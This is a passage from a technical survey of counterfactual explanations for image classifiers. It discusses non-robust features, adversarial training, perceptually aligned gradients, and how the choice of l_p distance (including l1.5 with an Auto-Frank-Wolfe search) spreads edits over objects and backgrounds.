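where the λ are the variances along the data's main directions. It equals the number of directions if all variances are the same, and is smaller if a few dominate. Since the starting images were noise, which already varies in every direction, much of the larger figure comes from the starting points. What it establishes is that nearly any noise image lies a short step from a region that the classifier confidently labels, say, "dog". Tests on smaller images found that photographs lie slightly closer still to such regions.

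Salvatore and colleagues repeated the test with CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text. Typical photographs score about 0.3 against a simple description. The search changed noise until it scored above 0.6 for "a photo of a bedroom", and it worked just as well for a string of random letters. In both cases, the results still looked like noise.

### The objection that the noise is real evidence

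*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the off-manifold part of an edit often reflects real patterns in photographs, too faint for people to see, that predict the class. On this view, a classifier trained only for accuracy will use these patterns just as it uses ears and tails. If so, a noisy edit may accurately show how the classifier decides rather than reveal a defect in it.

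They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive after an opponent makes the most damaging small change to each image. The patterns at issue are useful but not robust.

To test whether they exist, Ilyas and colleagues added a tiny perturbation to each training image that made a standard classifier assign it to another chosen class, then relabelled the image as that class. A picture that plainly shows a dog might be labelled "cat", so the whole dataset looks mislabelled to a person. They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

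| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the last row's dataset, all dogs might get the label "cat", so a classifier that learned from the visible content would call real dogs cats and do worse than guessing. The 43.7% accuracy in that row must come from the perturbations, which can only help on real photographs if similar patterns occur there.

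*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that researchers who at first doubted this result ended up replicating and extending it. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) finds non-robust features in medical images too, and notes that they look like noise when isolated. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test photographs on which robust classifiers do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard classifiers' errors to non-robust features. If that is right, these features affect how classifiers label ordinary images, not just images someone has tampered with.

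But the experiment doesn't show that every noisy edit contains real features. Ilyas and colleagues mention adversarial examples, built by another researcher, from which a new classifier learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and treats them as a separate category. CLIP's response to random letters looks like another example. No photographs of "kjdbfkw" exist, so CLIP can't have learned the matching noise pattern from them.

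Salvatore and colleagues make a broader argument against the features account. In robust classifiers, the whole region assigned to a class shrinks to far fewer dimensions. They think this is a larger reduction than one would expect if those classifiers merely ignored certain features. They may well be right, but the shrinkage doesn't explain how a classifier could learn from mislabelled pictures. The dispute is still open, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a third cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

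The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. In Haldar and colleagues' model, the faint pattern ζ is the same for all images in a cluster, including new ones, so it predicts the label. Ilyas and colleagues would count it as a useful, non-robust feature, even though changing it moves the image off the manifold. In Melamed and colleagues' proof, by contrast, the leftover weights have random values that carry no information about the class. A single noisy edit looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires training a new classifier on many such edits, as Ilyas and colleagues did.

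### True of the classifier, useless to the viewer

If the noise does consist of real features, the edit is faithful to the classifier, but Browne and Swift's complaint still applies because nobody can say what changed. The viewer learns only that some invisible pattern matters. That is useful to someone judging whether the classifier is safe to use, but almost any image and target class would show the same thing, so it explains little about why this jay was labelled a jay.

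Bordt and colleagues conclude that an explanation has to fit both the model and the data. A random tangent direction looks structured but doesn't depend on the classifier. The off-manifold part of a gradient does affect the classifier's output, but people can't make sense of it. In their user study, participants made 600 comparisons between the two parts of explanations for digits. They judged the tangent part more structured in 580 comparisons and the off-manifold part more structured in none.

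Srinivas and colleagues give another reason to discount a classifier's behaviour off the manifold. Even an ideal classifier, based on the true distribution of images in each class, has no defined output for an image that could never occur.

However, an edit kept on the manifold gives an incomplete account of the classifier. In the linear example, the tangent edit correctly describes ten weights but does not show that an edit half as long would have been enough. Ilyas and colleagues warn that explanation methods designed to produce readable results can hide features the classifier uses. They conclude that explanations cannot be both readable and faithful as long as the classifier relies on such features, and that the remedy has to begin with how the classifier is trained.

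## Classifiers trained to resist small perturbations

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to ignore faint patterns by showing it images that have been slightly altered to fool it. To change the resulting robust classifier's decision, a search over pixels usually has to add something a person can recognise, such as stripes for a zebra or antlers for a deer.

### The inner attack and the outer update

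Ordinary training lowers a network's average loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss near each image:

min over f of E[ max of L(y, f(z)) over all z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε ]

Here E is the average over training images x with correct labels y, and z is a changed version of x. The training radius ε is the largest change allowed.

Each training step starts with the inner attack, which uses projected gradient descent. The program follows the input gradient for a few steps to raise the loss, and whenever the image ends up farther than ε from x, it moves the image back to the nearest permitted point. The outer update then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked image, using its original label.

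*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras et al., 2019) used seven attack steps and a training radius of 3 for ImageNet. A change of that length, spread evenly over an image's 150,528 pixel values, alters each by about 2/255.

The invented linear classifier has ten tangent weights of 1 and 3,000 off-manifold weights of 0.1. The worst attack of length ε lowers its score by ε‖w‖, which is 3.2 points for ε = 0.5. Setting the 3,000 small weights to zero halves the drop to 1.6 points. If those weights did not improve accuracy, training can remove them without reducing accuracy, and the shortest edit then uses only the ten tangent directions.

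### From making pictures to explaining decisions

Tsipras and colleagues had noticed that attacks on robust classifiers add visible features of the wrong class. Santurkar and colleagues used this effect to make pictures rather than to explain decisions. They generated images, filled in missing parts and turned horses into zebras, in each case by raising a score of one robust ResNet-50. Their ImageNet classifier was only 45% accurate, but it could still produce features for 1,000 classes. To turn one kind of object into another with this classifier, they allowed changes of up to length 60, or 20 times the training radius. Adversarial training gives no guarantee at that distance, so the recognisable features there are an experimental finding.

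The generated images were recognisable but not fully realistic. They scored better than images from BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, on the Inception Score (259 against 233), which rewards images that a standard classifier labels confidently. They did much worse on FID (36.0 against 7.4), which measures how far a set of images lies from real ones. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their Inception Score is inflated because their images are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to fool other classifiers too.

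One robust classifier had apparently learned to associate horses with blue sky, so edits meant to turn zebras into horses failed. Adversarial training stops a classifier from relying on faint patterns, but the classifier can still rely on a visible spurious feature.

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) turned the technique into a method of explanation in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*. They searched for the image with the highest target score within a fixed distance of the original, and used no generative model because they wanted the classifier itself to determine which changes were meaningful. Ordinary classifiers again produced only noise, but robust ones produced features such as pointed ears on cats and wheels on cars. In larger photographs, these features were often misaligned, which made the edits recognizable as synthetic.

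Augustin and colleagues also changed the training. Their method, RATIO, adds a second attack on images from outside the dataset:

E[ max of L(y, f(z)) near x ] + λ E[ max of L(uniform, f(z)) near x′ ]

Here x′ is an unrelated image, and "uniform" means equal probability for every class. The second term trains the classifier to give low confidence until class features appear. On CIFAR-10, RATIO produced edits much like those from ordinary adversarial training. The two differed more clearly when the search started from unrelated images, where the classifier with ordinary adversarial training gave high confidence before strong features were visible.

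### Why the gradients become readable

Srinivas and colleagues attribute the recognisable features to the direction of the input gradient. Researchers call gradients "perceptually aligned" when they highlight what people see as relevant. The explanation uses two definitions, in which f is the classifier's output for one class and P is again the projection onto the tangent space.

Relative off-manifold robustness compares the effect of the off-manifold part of random noise, u_off = u − Pu, with the effect of the whole noise u. A classifier has this property to degree ρ₁ if

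E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] ≤ ρ₁

On-manifold gradient alignment limits how much of the gradient points off the manifold. A classifier has this property to degree ρ₂ if

‖∇f(x) − P∇f(x)‖² / ‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ ρ₂

Theorem 1 states that the two properties are equivalent, with ρ₁ = ρ₂, for normally distributed noise whose size shrinks to zero. The proof replaces f(x + u) − f(x) with its first-order approximation, ∇f(x)·u. If each component of u has variance σ², the average of (∇f(x)·u)² is σ²‖∇f(x)‖². For the off-manifold part of the noise, the average is σ²‖∇f(x) − P∇f(x)‖², because the tangent part of the gradient contributes nothing. Dividing the second average by the first cancels σ² and leaves the ratio in the alignment definition.

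The smallest ρ a classifier satisfies is therefore the fraction of its gradient's squared length that comes from the off-manifold component. For the invented linear classifier, this fraction falls from 0.75 to 0 once training removes the small weights.

Theorem 1 holds for any smooth classifier, so it doesn't explain why robust training lowers ρ. Srinivas and colleagues offer an argument based on a simpler form of robust training, which penalises the squared length of the gradient. That length splits into two parts:

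loss + λ‖tangent part‖² + λ‖off-manifold part‖²

The classifier needs the tangent part to tell images apart, so shrinking it raises the loss. If the training images lie on the manifold, shrinking the off-manifold part does not raise the loss. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have not rigorously proved that robust training works this way. The argument is also weaker if some of the faint predictive patterns described by Ilyas and colleagues lie off the manifold, because removing them would then reduce accuracy.

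### Three regimes of robustness

To test the explanation, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with several robust training methods, each at many strengths. They estimated 128 tangent directions at each image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images. They then measured how much random tangent and off-manifold changes of a fixed size altered the classifier's output.

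With little or no robust training, the classifiers reacted more strongly to off-manifold changes than to tangent ones. As training became more robust, the reaction to off-manifold changes steadily weakened while the reaction to tangent changes stayed roughly constant. Eventually the reaction to tangent changes weakened too, and accuracy fell steeply.

A classifier can react more weakly to off-manifold changes than to tangent ones and still have most of its gradient off the manifold. A random off-manifold change is spread over about 2,900 directions, and a random tangent change over 128. Under the first-order approximation, a classifier that reacts equally to both has about 96% of its gradient's squared length off the manifold.

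Srinivas and colleagues also measured perceptual alignment directly. The natural benchmark was the gradient of the ideal, or Bayes-optimal, classifier. Since nobody has that classifier, they used the gradient of log p(x|y), the direction in which an image becomes more typical of its class or, in the main CIFAR-10 test, of the dataset as a whole. A diffusion model supplies an estimate:

(D(x, σ) − x) / σ²

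where D(x, σ) is the model's denoised version of x at noise level σ. They then compared the two gradients, viewed as pictures, with LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance based on another network's internal responses.

The similarity rose with robustness, peaked and then declined. Srinivas and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | Off-manifold changes | Tangent changes | Accuracy | Gradients |
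|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Strong effect | Strong effect | High | Noisy |
| Bayes-aligned | Weak effect | Strong effect | Still good | Perceptually aligned |
| Excessive | Weak effect | Weak effect | Low | No longer aligned |

They found the same rise and fall on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. On full-size ImageNet, they used existing robust classifiers and found only the rise.

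### How much robustness an edit needs

Boreiko and colleagues trained five CIFAR-10 classifiers that differed only in their training radius, used each to edit images, and examined the results.

| Training radius | Accuracy | Average FID of edits | Judgement by eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.6% | 34.3 | Not robust enough |
| 0.25 | 90.8% | 31.4 | Good |
| 0.5 | 88.8% | 31.7 | Good |
| 0.75 | 84.8% | 32.3 | Good |
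| 1.0 | 80.6% | 31.9 | More artefacts |

The FID scores for edits limited by Euclidean distance hardly support the judgement by eye. The classifier with radius 1.0 scored slightly better than the one with 0.75. With the l1.5 distance, which favours more concentrated edits, even the classifier with radius 0.1 scored better than the one with 0.75 (31.6 against 32.2). The judgement that the useful range is 0.25 to 0.75 is therefore based mainly on how a few pictures looked to the researchers.

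Santurkar and colleagues disagree about the upper end. They trained their CIFAR-10 classifier with a radius of 0.5 and report that 1.0 gives nearly identical results. But artefacts may have mattered less to them, because they were mostly generating pictures, with changes of up to length 30, whereas Boreiko and colleagues limited edits to 2.5. The edits by Augustin and colleagues give a reason for caution about large radii, because class features already appeared at a distance of 1.0. A classifier trained to give the same prediction beyond that distance would have to miss some real changes of class, which fits the excessive regime.

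Training against smaller perturbations helps preserve accuracy. *MAGIC* (2022) likewise uses a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained against only very small changes, which stays accurate and can still be used to generate images.

The difference between robust and ordinary classifiers is much clearer than the differences between radii. On ImageNet, Boreiko and colleagues' edits had an average FID of 40.1 with a standard ResNet-50 and 15.6 with a robust one. But resistance to attack doesn't guarantee good edits. One CIFAR-10 classifier, trained only with random noise, withstood attacks of length 0.5 on 71.4% of images, slightly more than any of the five classifiers in the table. Yet its edits barely changed the image and showed few features of the target class.

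### The cost in accuracy and realism

Robust classifiers usually make more mistakes on unaltered images:

| Task | Standard classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (Augustin and colleagues) | 96.2% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (Augustin and colleagues) | 81.5% | 70.6% |
| ImageNet (Boreiko and colleagues) | 76.0% | 57.5% |

RATIO with a smaller training radius reduced the loss of accuracy, reaching 93.5% on CIFAR-10 and 74.4% on CIFAR-100. Part of the loss may be an unavoidable result of giving up the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues identified.

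Overall accuracy can understate how much robust training worsens a medical classifier. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful*, trained classifiers to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. With robust training, accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 90.0%, but most of the photographs show healthy eyes. Balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, fell from 80.7% to 74.4%.

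Robust classifiers didn't make the retinal edits realistic either. Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers tried to pick the edited image out of sets of three, where guessing would be right 33% of the time. The ophthalmologists recognised 90.4% of the edits made directly on pixels with robust gradients, and the AI researchers 80.6%. Some of these edits removed signs of disease by drawing artificial-looking lines over them. When a diffusion model made the edits instead, the participants did little better than chance. So a robust gradient can supply meaningful features and still take the image off the data manifold.

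Recognisable features also don't show that a classifier groups images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) makes this point after testing four robust ImageNet classifiers and evaluating 17 more.

### Explaining one classifier with another

The largest objection to using a robust classifier is that the edits it produces explain its own decisions, not those of the ordinary classifier that a hospital or company uses and wants to understand.

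One reply is that two classifiers trained on the same images share many faults, so the robust one can stand in for the other. For example, when Boreiko and colleagues used their robust ImageNet classifier to edit images towards "granny smith", a kind of apple, the edits kept adding marks that resembled text. Many training images of these apples carried a stock-photo watermark. When the researchers added the watermark to test images, precision, the share of images classified as "granny smith" that really showed one, fell from 61.1% to 43.8% for the robust classifier and from 90.3% to 53.2% for a standard ResNet-50.

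The watermark test confirmed the fault directly in the ordinary classifier, and any finding from a stand-in classifier needs a similar check. A stand-in also can't reveal the faint patterns that only the ordinary classifier uses, because adversarial training is designed to remove reliance on them.

A robust classifier can also guide counterfactual edits for an ordinary one. In the retinal study, a diffusion model added barely noticeable signs of disease to healthy eyes when guided by the ordinary classifier alone, but clear signs when guided by the robust one. Ilanchezian and colleagues therefore combined the two classifiers' gradients using cone projection, which keeps the robust gradient within a limited angle of the ordinary one.

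Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, use a robust network only to measure the distance between images. Two images are close if they produce similar responses in several of its layers. The method builds a path of generated images from the original to an example of the target class, keeping neighbouring images close by this measure. It then moves the end of the path back towards the original, as long as the ordinary classifier still assigns it the target class.

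On pictures of animal faces, this method changed the ordinary classifier's decision 95% of the time. REVISE, an older method that penalises pixel distance, did so 98% of the time, and its edits stayed closer to the original in Euclidean pixel distance (0.73 against 1.14). But they were much farther away by LPIPS (0.85 against 0.24) and less realistic by FID (18.5 against 8.3). Zaher and colleagues' method answers the objection better than a stand-in classifier does, because an edit succeeds only if it changes the ordinary classifier's own decision. Each successful edit shows a visible change that is enough to do this, though a fainter change might also be enough.

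Other researchers avoid the second classifier. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, prune the ordinary classifier's gradient, confine the edit to a region that other explanation methods identify as important, and use a diffusion model to keep the edit realistic. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, instead change the classifier that people will use. They generate counterfactuals during training and adjust the classifier so that its counterfactuals become plausible, which also makes it more resistant to attack.

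## Why edits spread over the whole picture

A robust classifier makes the features in an edit recognisable, but it doesn't keep them on the object. Augustin and colleagues limited their edits by Euclidean distance, and when Boreiko and colleagues did the same, the edits changed pixels all over the background in both small CIFAR-10 pictures and full-size ImageNet photographs. Much of this spread comes from the distance measure. With the same classifier and starting gradient, an edit can cover the whole picture or change only a few hundred pixel values, depending on how the distance measure adds up the changes.

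### How the budget divides the change

Let δᵢ be the change to pixel value i. Most searches over pixels measure the size of an edit by an l_p distance:

‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ |δᵢ|^p)^(1/p)

For p = 1 this is the sum of the absolute changes, and for p = 2 it is the Euclidean distance. As p approaches infinity, it approaches the largest absolute change.

For a small edit, the target score rises by about Σ gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the input gradient at pixel value i. The best edit within a budget ε therefore solves

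maximise Σ gᵢδᵢ, subject to Σ |δᵢ|^p ≤ ε^p

Each δᵢ should have the same sign as gᵢ, so only the sizes remain to be found. Increasing |δᵢ| by a tiny amount adds |gᵢ| times that amount to the score and uses up p|δᵢ|^(p−1) times that amount of the budget. At the best edit, the ratio of gain to cost must be the same for every pixel. If it weren't, moving some of the budget from a pixel with a low ratio to one with a high ratio would raise the score further. With μ for the common ratio,

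|gᵢ| / (p|δᵢ|^(p−1)) = μ, so |δᵢ| = (|gᵢ| / pμ)^(1/(p−1))

The value of μ follows from the condition that the edit uses the whole budget. The change to each pixel is thus proportional to |gᵢ|^(1/(p−1)), and the exponent controls how much the edit favours pixels with steep gradients:

- At p = ∞ the exponent is 0, so every pixel changes by the same amount. This is the sign step of Goodfellow and colleagues.
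- At p = 2 the exponent is 1, so the change is proportional to the gradient.
- At p = 1.5 the exponent is 2, so the change is proportional to the squared gradient.
- As p approaches 1 the exponent grows without limit, and the whole budget goes to the pixel with the steepest gradient.

### Many weak pixels against a few strong ones

In a hypothetical greyscale picture of 10,000 pixels, a bird covers 1,000 pixels, each with a gradient of 3. The other 9,000 pixels are background, each with a gradient of 1.

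| Distance | Change to a bird pixel, relative to a background pixel | Background's share of the total change | Background's share of the rise in score | Budget needed to get the same rise from the bird alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 1 | 90% | 75% | 4 times |
| l2 | 3 | 75% | 50% | 1.41 times |
| l1.5 | 9 | 50% | 25% | 1.10 times |
| l1 | All change on the bird | 0% | 0% | The same |

With the l2 distance, each bird pixel changes three times as much as each background pixel. But there are nine times as many background pixels, so three quarters of the total change falls on the background. Each background pixel has little effect on the classifier's score, but together they account for half of its rise.

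The last column compares the largest rise an edit can achieve with and without the background. That rise is ε‖g‖_q, where q = p/(p − 1). For l2, ‖g‖₂ is √18,000, or 134, for the whole picture and √9,000, or 95, for the bird alone, so an edit confined to the bird needs 41% more budget to achieve the same rise. With l1.5 it needs only 10% more. Lowering p therefore makes changes to the background much less useful, though it doesn't forbid them as a mask would.

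These figures describe one small step. In a real search, the gradient changes as the image changes, and pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. The example also assumes that the gradients are steeper on the bird. If a classifier relies heavily on something in the background, such as a stock-photo watermark, a sharper distance concentrates the edit there instead.

### Specks, repainted backgrounds and a compromise

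Edits that minimise l1 distance change the fewest pixels, but on photographs they produce specks. As in the law-school example, when distance is the sum of absolute differences, the best edit makes the whole change where it raises the score most. In the linear problem, the pixel value with the steepest gradient therefore moves all the way to 0 or 1 before the next one starts. The red, green and blue values of a pixel count separately, so one may reach its limit while the others stay the same, which explains the extreme, unnatural colours in the dung beetle picture. Boreiko and colleagues limited the total change in their l1 edits on ImageNet to 400, enough for 400 full-range changes, or about 0.3% of the values in a photograph.

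With the l2 distance, by contrast, the edit changes every pixel whose gradient isn't exactly zero. The worst-rated examples in the user study by Boreiko and colleagues included l1 edits that made intense changes in tiny spots and l2 edits that covered the entire image.

Boreiko and colleagues therefore proposed l1.5 as a compromise. It still changes every pixel with a nonzero gradient, but a pixel with a third of another's gradient changes only a ninth as much. In their examples, the visible changes mostly fall on the object and blend into it.

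### The Auto-Frank-Wolfe search

Limiting an edit by its l1.5 norm makes the search harder, because projected gradient descent needs a quick way to find the nearest permitted image. A simple formula gives that image for l2 and l∞, and a fast algorithm finds it for l1, but neither exists for l1.5. Boreiko and colleagues therefore adapted the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, an optimisation method that never leaves the permitted set.

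Each iteration begins with a linear step. The program treats the gradient at the current image x as if it held everywhere, and finds the permitted image s that would then have the highest target score:

s = argmax of Σ gᵢsᵢ, subject to ‖s − x₀‖ₚ ≤ ε and every pixel value of s between 0 and 1

This is the problem solved above with one extra condition, the limits on pixel values. Boreiko and colleagues prove that the solution has the same form with a cap:

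|δᵢ| = min{ rᵢ, (|gᵢ| / pμ)^(1/(p−1)) }

Here δ is the difference between s and the original image x₀, and rᵢ is how far a pixel value can move before it reaches 0 or 1. For example, an original value of 0.9 that should increase has rᵢ = 0.1. When some pixels reach their limits, μ falls and the others receive the unused budget. The program finds the right μ by sorting the pixel values, which takes O(d log d) time for d values. Earlier Frank-Wolfe attacks ignored the limits during this step and cut off the excess afterwards, which leaves part of the budget unused. Including the limits gave a small but consistent improvement.

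The image s may be far from x, where the gradient is no longer accurate, so the search moves only part of the way towards it:

new x = (1 − γ)x + γs

The step size γ lies between 0 and 1. The permitted set is convex, meaning it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. Since x and s are both permitted, their mixture is too.

Earlier versions kept γ fixed or reduced it on a preset schedule, and researchers had to find good settings by trial. Auto-Frank-Wolfe starts at γ = 0.75 and adjusts it during the search, using a rule from the AutoPGD attack. Boreiko and colleagues ran 75 iterations from each of several random starts and kept the image with the highest target score.

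On 1,000 ImageNet photographs with an l2 budget, for which projected methods also work, Auto-Frank-Wolfe reached higher target scores than all the older Frank-Wolfe versions tested and slightly lower scores than AutoPGD. On CIFAR-10, two of the older versions did better than Auto-Frank-Wolfe.

Boreiko and colleagues used AutoPGD to search for their l1 and l2 edits but Auto-Frank-Wolfe for l1.5, so the search method could also explain differences between the edits. To check, they made l2 edits with both methods. The final target scores were similar across 10,000 edits, so the differences probably come mainly from the choice of distance.

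### Evidence for the l1.5 distance

Boreiko and colleagues chose ImageNet budgets of 50 for l1.5 and 12 for l2 so that l1.5 edits would not look more restrained just because they were allowed less change. Their l1.5 edits had an average Euclidean length of 11.0, close to the 12 allowed for l2 edits.

The realism score is the average of two FID scores, one for edits of images from the dataset and one for edits of images from elsewhere. The comparison covers robust classifiers before and after a short extra round of training (fine-tuning) that made them resist l1 and l∞ attacks as well as l2 attacks.

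| Classifier | l1 | l1.5 | l2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 51.3 | 32.4 | 34.9 |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | 31.5 | 26.3 | 26.7 |
| ImageNet, robust | 27.6 | 16.4 | 15.6 |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | 22.6 | 14.8 | 15.5 |

The FID scores are clearly worst for l1 but nearly the same for l1.5 and l2, and l2 scores better on ImageNet before fine-tuning. Edits can also get good FID scores because they barely change the image. For one non-robust classifier, l1.5 edits of dataset images scored well because the search reached full confidence after very small changes. The case for l1.5 over l2 therefore has to rest on where the changes fall and how people judge them.

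In the user study, 18 participants looked at edits of 94 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they saw an l1, an l1.5 and an l2 edit, and marked which looked realistic, which introduced meaningful features of the target class, and which made subtle yet understandable changes. They could mark several edits or none.

| Judgement | l1 | l1.5 | l2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 23.5% | 38.2% | 33.8% |
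| Subtle yet understandable | 34.7% | 49.1% | 41.5% |

Another version of the paper gives higher percentages in the same order: 37.6%, 49.4% and 43.8% for realism, and 46.5%, 65.8% and 55.6% for subtlety. In that version, participants found meaningful features slightly more often in l2 edits (73.6%) than in l1.5 edits (72.5%). The results favour l1.5 for subtlety and, by a smaller margin, for realism. But in both versions, participants judged fewer than half of the l1.5 edits realistic.

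The most direct evidence about spread comes from ImageNet-S, a set of ImageNet photographs with hand-drawn object outlines. Boreiko and colleagues selected 2,048 photographs with a single connected object and added up the absolute changes inside and outside its outline. With the l1.5 norm, 57% of the change fell on the object, compared with 45% with the l2 norm. The average distance of the changes from the object, weighted by their size, was 14.4 pixels with l1.5 and 21.2 with l2.

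They also marked the most heavily changed pixels, enough to account for 95% of the total change, and compared this region with the outline. The score was the area the two share divided by their combined area. It was 0.38 for l1.5, 0.35 for l2 and only 0.05 for l1, whose few changed pixels are on the object but cover almost none of it.

The background's share of the change therefore fell from 55% to 43%, a smaller drop than in the invented picture, where it fell from 75% to 50%. Some of the remaining background change may be appropriate. Boreiko and colleagues point out that an ideal edit may need to change pixels outside the object, for instance when the new object has a different shape.

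### Retinal photographs

*Visual explanations for the detection of diabetic retinopathy from retinal fundus images* (Boreiko, Ilanchezian et al., 2022) compared edits of retinal photographs with p = 1.5, 2 and 4, and the more widely spread edits looked better. At p = 4 the exponent is 1/3, and the background in the invented picture would take 86% of the change. When the goal was to strengthen the evidence for disease in a diseased eye, the l1.5 edits made concentrated, cartoon-like changes. The l4 edits looked much more natural, even though they added new lesions where the original had none.

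A likely reason is that retinal images don't have a distinct object and background, as a photo of a bird does. Signs of diabetic retinopathy can appear in many places across the retina, so an edit that spreads out may still be changing relevant areas. However, when the example eye was edited to look healthy, the classifier's confidence reached only 0.92 with l4, compared with 0.99 with l1.5 and 1.00 with l2.

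The researchers also measured how well the most strongly changed pixels overlapped with lesions that experts had marked in 41 photographs, using the same measure as for ImageNet-S. With an average of an ordinary and a robust classifier, the overlap was 0.13 for l1.5 and 0.12 for both l2 and l4, with a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.06. With an ordinary classifier alone, it was 0.07 for all three distances. The choice of classifier therefore mattered far more for finding lesions than the choice of p, which mainly affected how the edits looked.

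The researchers suggest that even the less natural edits are useful as an exaggerated picture of the features the classifier associates with the disease.

The best distance measure varies with the images, so a method can look good under one measure and poor under another. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) counts an edit as successful only if it changes the decision and stays within a set distance of the original. It reports results under l1, l2, LPIPS and SSIM (a score of structural similarity between images), which at least shows whether a method's advantage depends on the measure.

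### Measuring distance inside a network

An l_p distance between two images does not depend on where the pixels are. Shuffling the pixels of the original and the edited image in the same way leaves the distance unchanged, so the same changes give the same distance whether they form a beak or are scattered across the picture. An alternative is to compare a network's responses to the two images.

In *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, Elliott, Law and Russell (2021) ask why the smallest edit that changes the label "bird" doesn't alter the bird's pixels. One explanation they discuss is that many small changes add up. Another is that a carefully chosen small change can grow exponentially as it passes through the network's many layers. A search for the smallest edit will find such changes.

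Their remedy is to penalise changes in the network's inner layers as well as in the pixels:

(M(x) − T)² + λ′ Σ ‖C_l(x) − C_l(x₀)‖² + λ‖x − x₀‖²

M(x) is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class, so the decision changes when M(x) falls below zero. T is a negative target value. C_l(x) is the response of layer l to the image, and the sum runs over the chosen layers. A change that starts small and grows inside the network now incurs a large penalty.

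As Elliott and colleagues extended the penalty to higher layers, the changes became more compact and concentrated on the object. They used the changes to draw boxes around objects in 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The error rate was 52.6% when the penalty covered only the first layer, 42.5% with the best range of middle layers, and 57.4% when it covered only the last layer. The method also wrongly highlighted things near the object, such as a person's legs behind a lawnmower.

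These edits remain invisible to the eye. Elliott and colleagues blur the differences and display them as a map of important regions. This reduces the spread, but the map shows only where the classifier is sensitive, not what would have to look different to change its prediction.

Zaher and colleagues also see a risk in using an ordinary classifier's responses to measure distance, because faint patterns that mislead the classifier can also distort the distance. They dispute Browne and Swift's view that no distance can separate explanations from attacks, citing their own results with a robust network. But their method also restricts the search to generated images, so the distance may not be the only reason for those results.

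### Changes that need many pixels

Counting changed pixels is a poor way to measure how few concepts an edit changes. Turning a white ball yellow is a single change to a viewer, but it affects every visible pixel of the ball.

Boreiko and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to turn a soccer ball into a tennis ball. The ball consisted mostly of pure black and white pixels, and even an l1.5 limit of 100 was too small to make it yellow. Under that limit, Σ |δᵢ|^1.5 can be at most 100^1.5, or 1,000. Turning a white pixel pure yellow means lowering its blue value from 1 to 0, which adds 1 to the sum, so the edit can turn at most 1,000 white pixels yellow, about 2% of a photograph with 50,176 pixels. The same limit would allow about 31,600 pixel values to change by 0.1 each, enough for a faint tint over a large area but not for a new colour.

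The classifier's confidence was a partial sign of this failure. Valid edits typically reached at least 97% confidence, but the soccer ball edit stayed below 80% even with the largest budget.

The right budget thus depends on the pair of classes. Boreiko and colleagues mostly chose targets close to the original class in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, because some pairs would require repainting the whole picture. A larger budget doesn't always help, since the new object also needs a plausible place in the picture. In one edit from "flagpole" to "crutch", the search drew a ghostly crutch over the flagpole because there was no better place for it on the lighthouse or in the sea behind it.

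A search can instead apply a sparse distance to a generative model's compressed description of the image. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) tested this on a model that estimates age from a photograph of a face. When the search used a distance on the pixels, both the picture and the predicted age barely changed. When it used no distance, the edits were aggressive and included changes with no clear meaning. An l2 distance on the compressed description reduced these changes somewhat, and an l1 distance reduced them more, leaving mostly changes that a viewer could interpret. The comparison relies on inspecting example images, but it suggests sparsity is more useful when each number being changed describes more than a single pixel.

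## Background edits that are errors and background edits that are findings

Even with the l1.5 distance, the edits by Boreiko and colleagues changed some of the background. Such changes may be a by-product of the editing method, or they may show that the classifier relies on the background. The edited image alone is often not enough to tell which, so anyone who wants to use it as an explanation needs other evidence.

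### Four reasons why a background changes

A counterfactual edit may change the background because the classifier uses it. If most wolves in the training photographs stand in snow, a classifier can learn to treat snow as evidence for "wolf", and adding snow then raises the "wolf" score.

The other three reasons come from the method. A distance such as l2 penalizes many small background changes only lightly. A generative model may have learned object and background together, so that changing one also changes the other. And a method that passes the photograph through a generative model has to encode and rebuild it, which slightly alters every part of the picture even when nobody asks for an edit.

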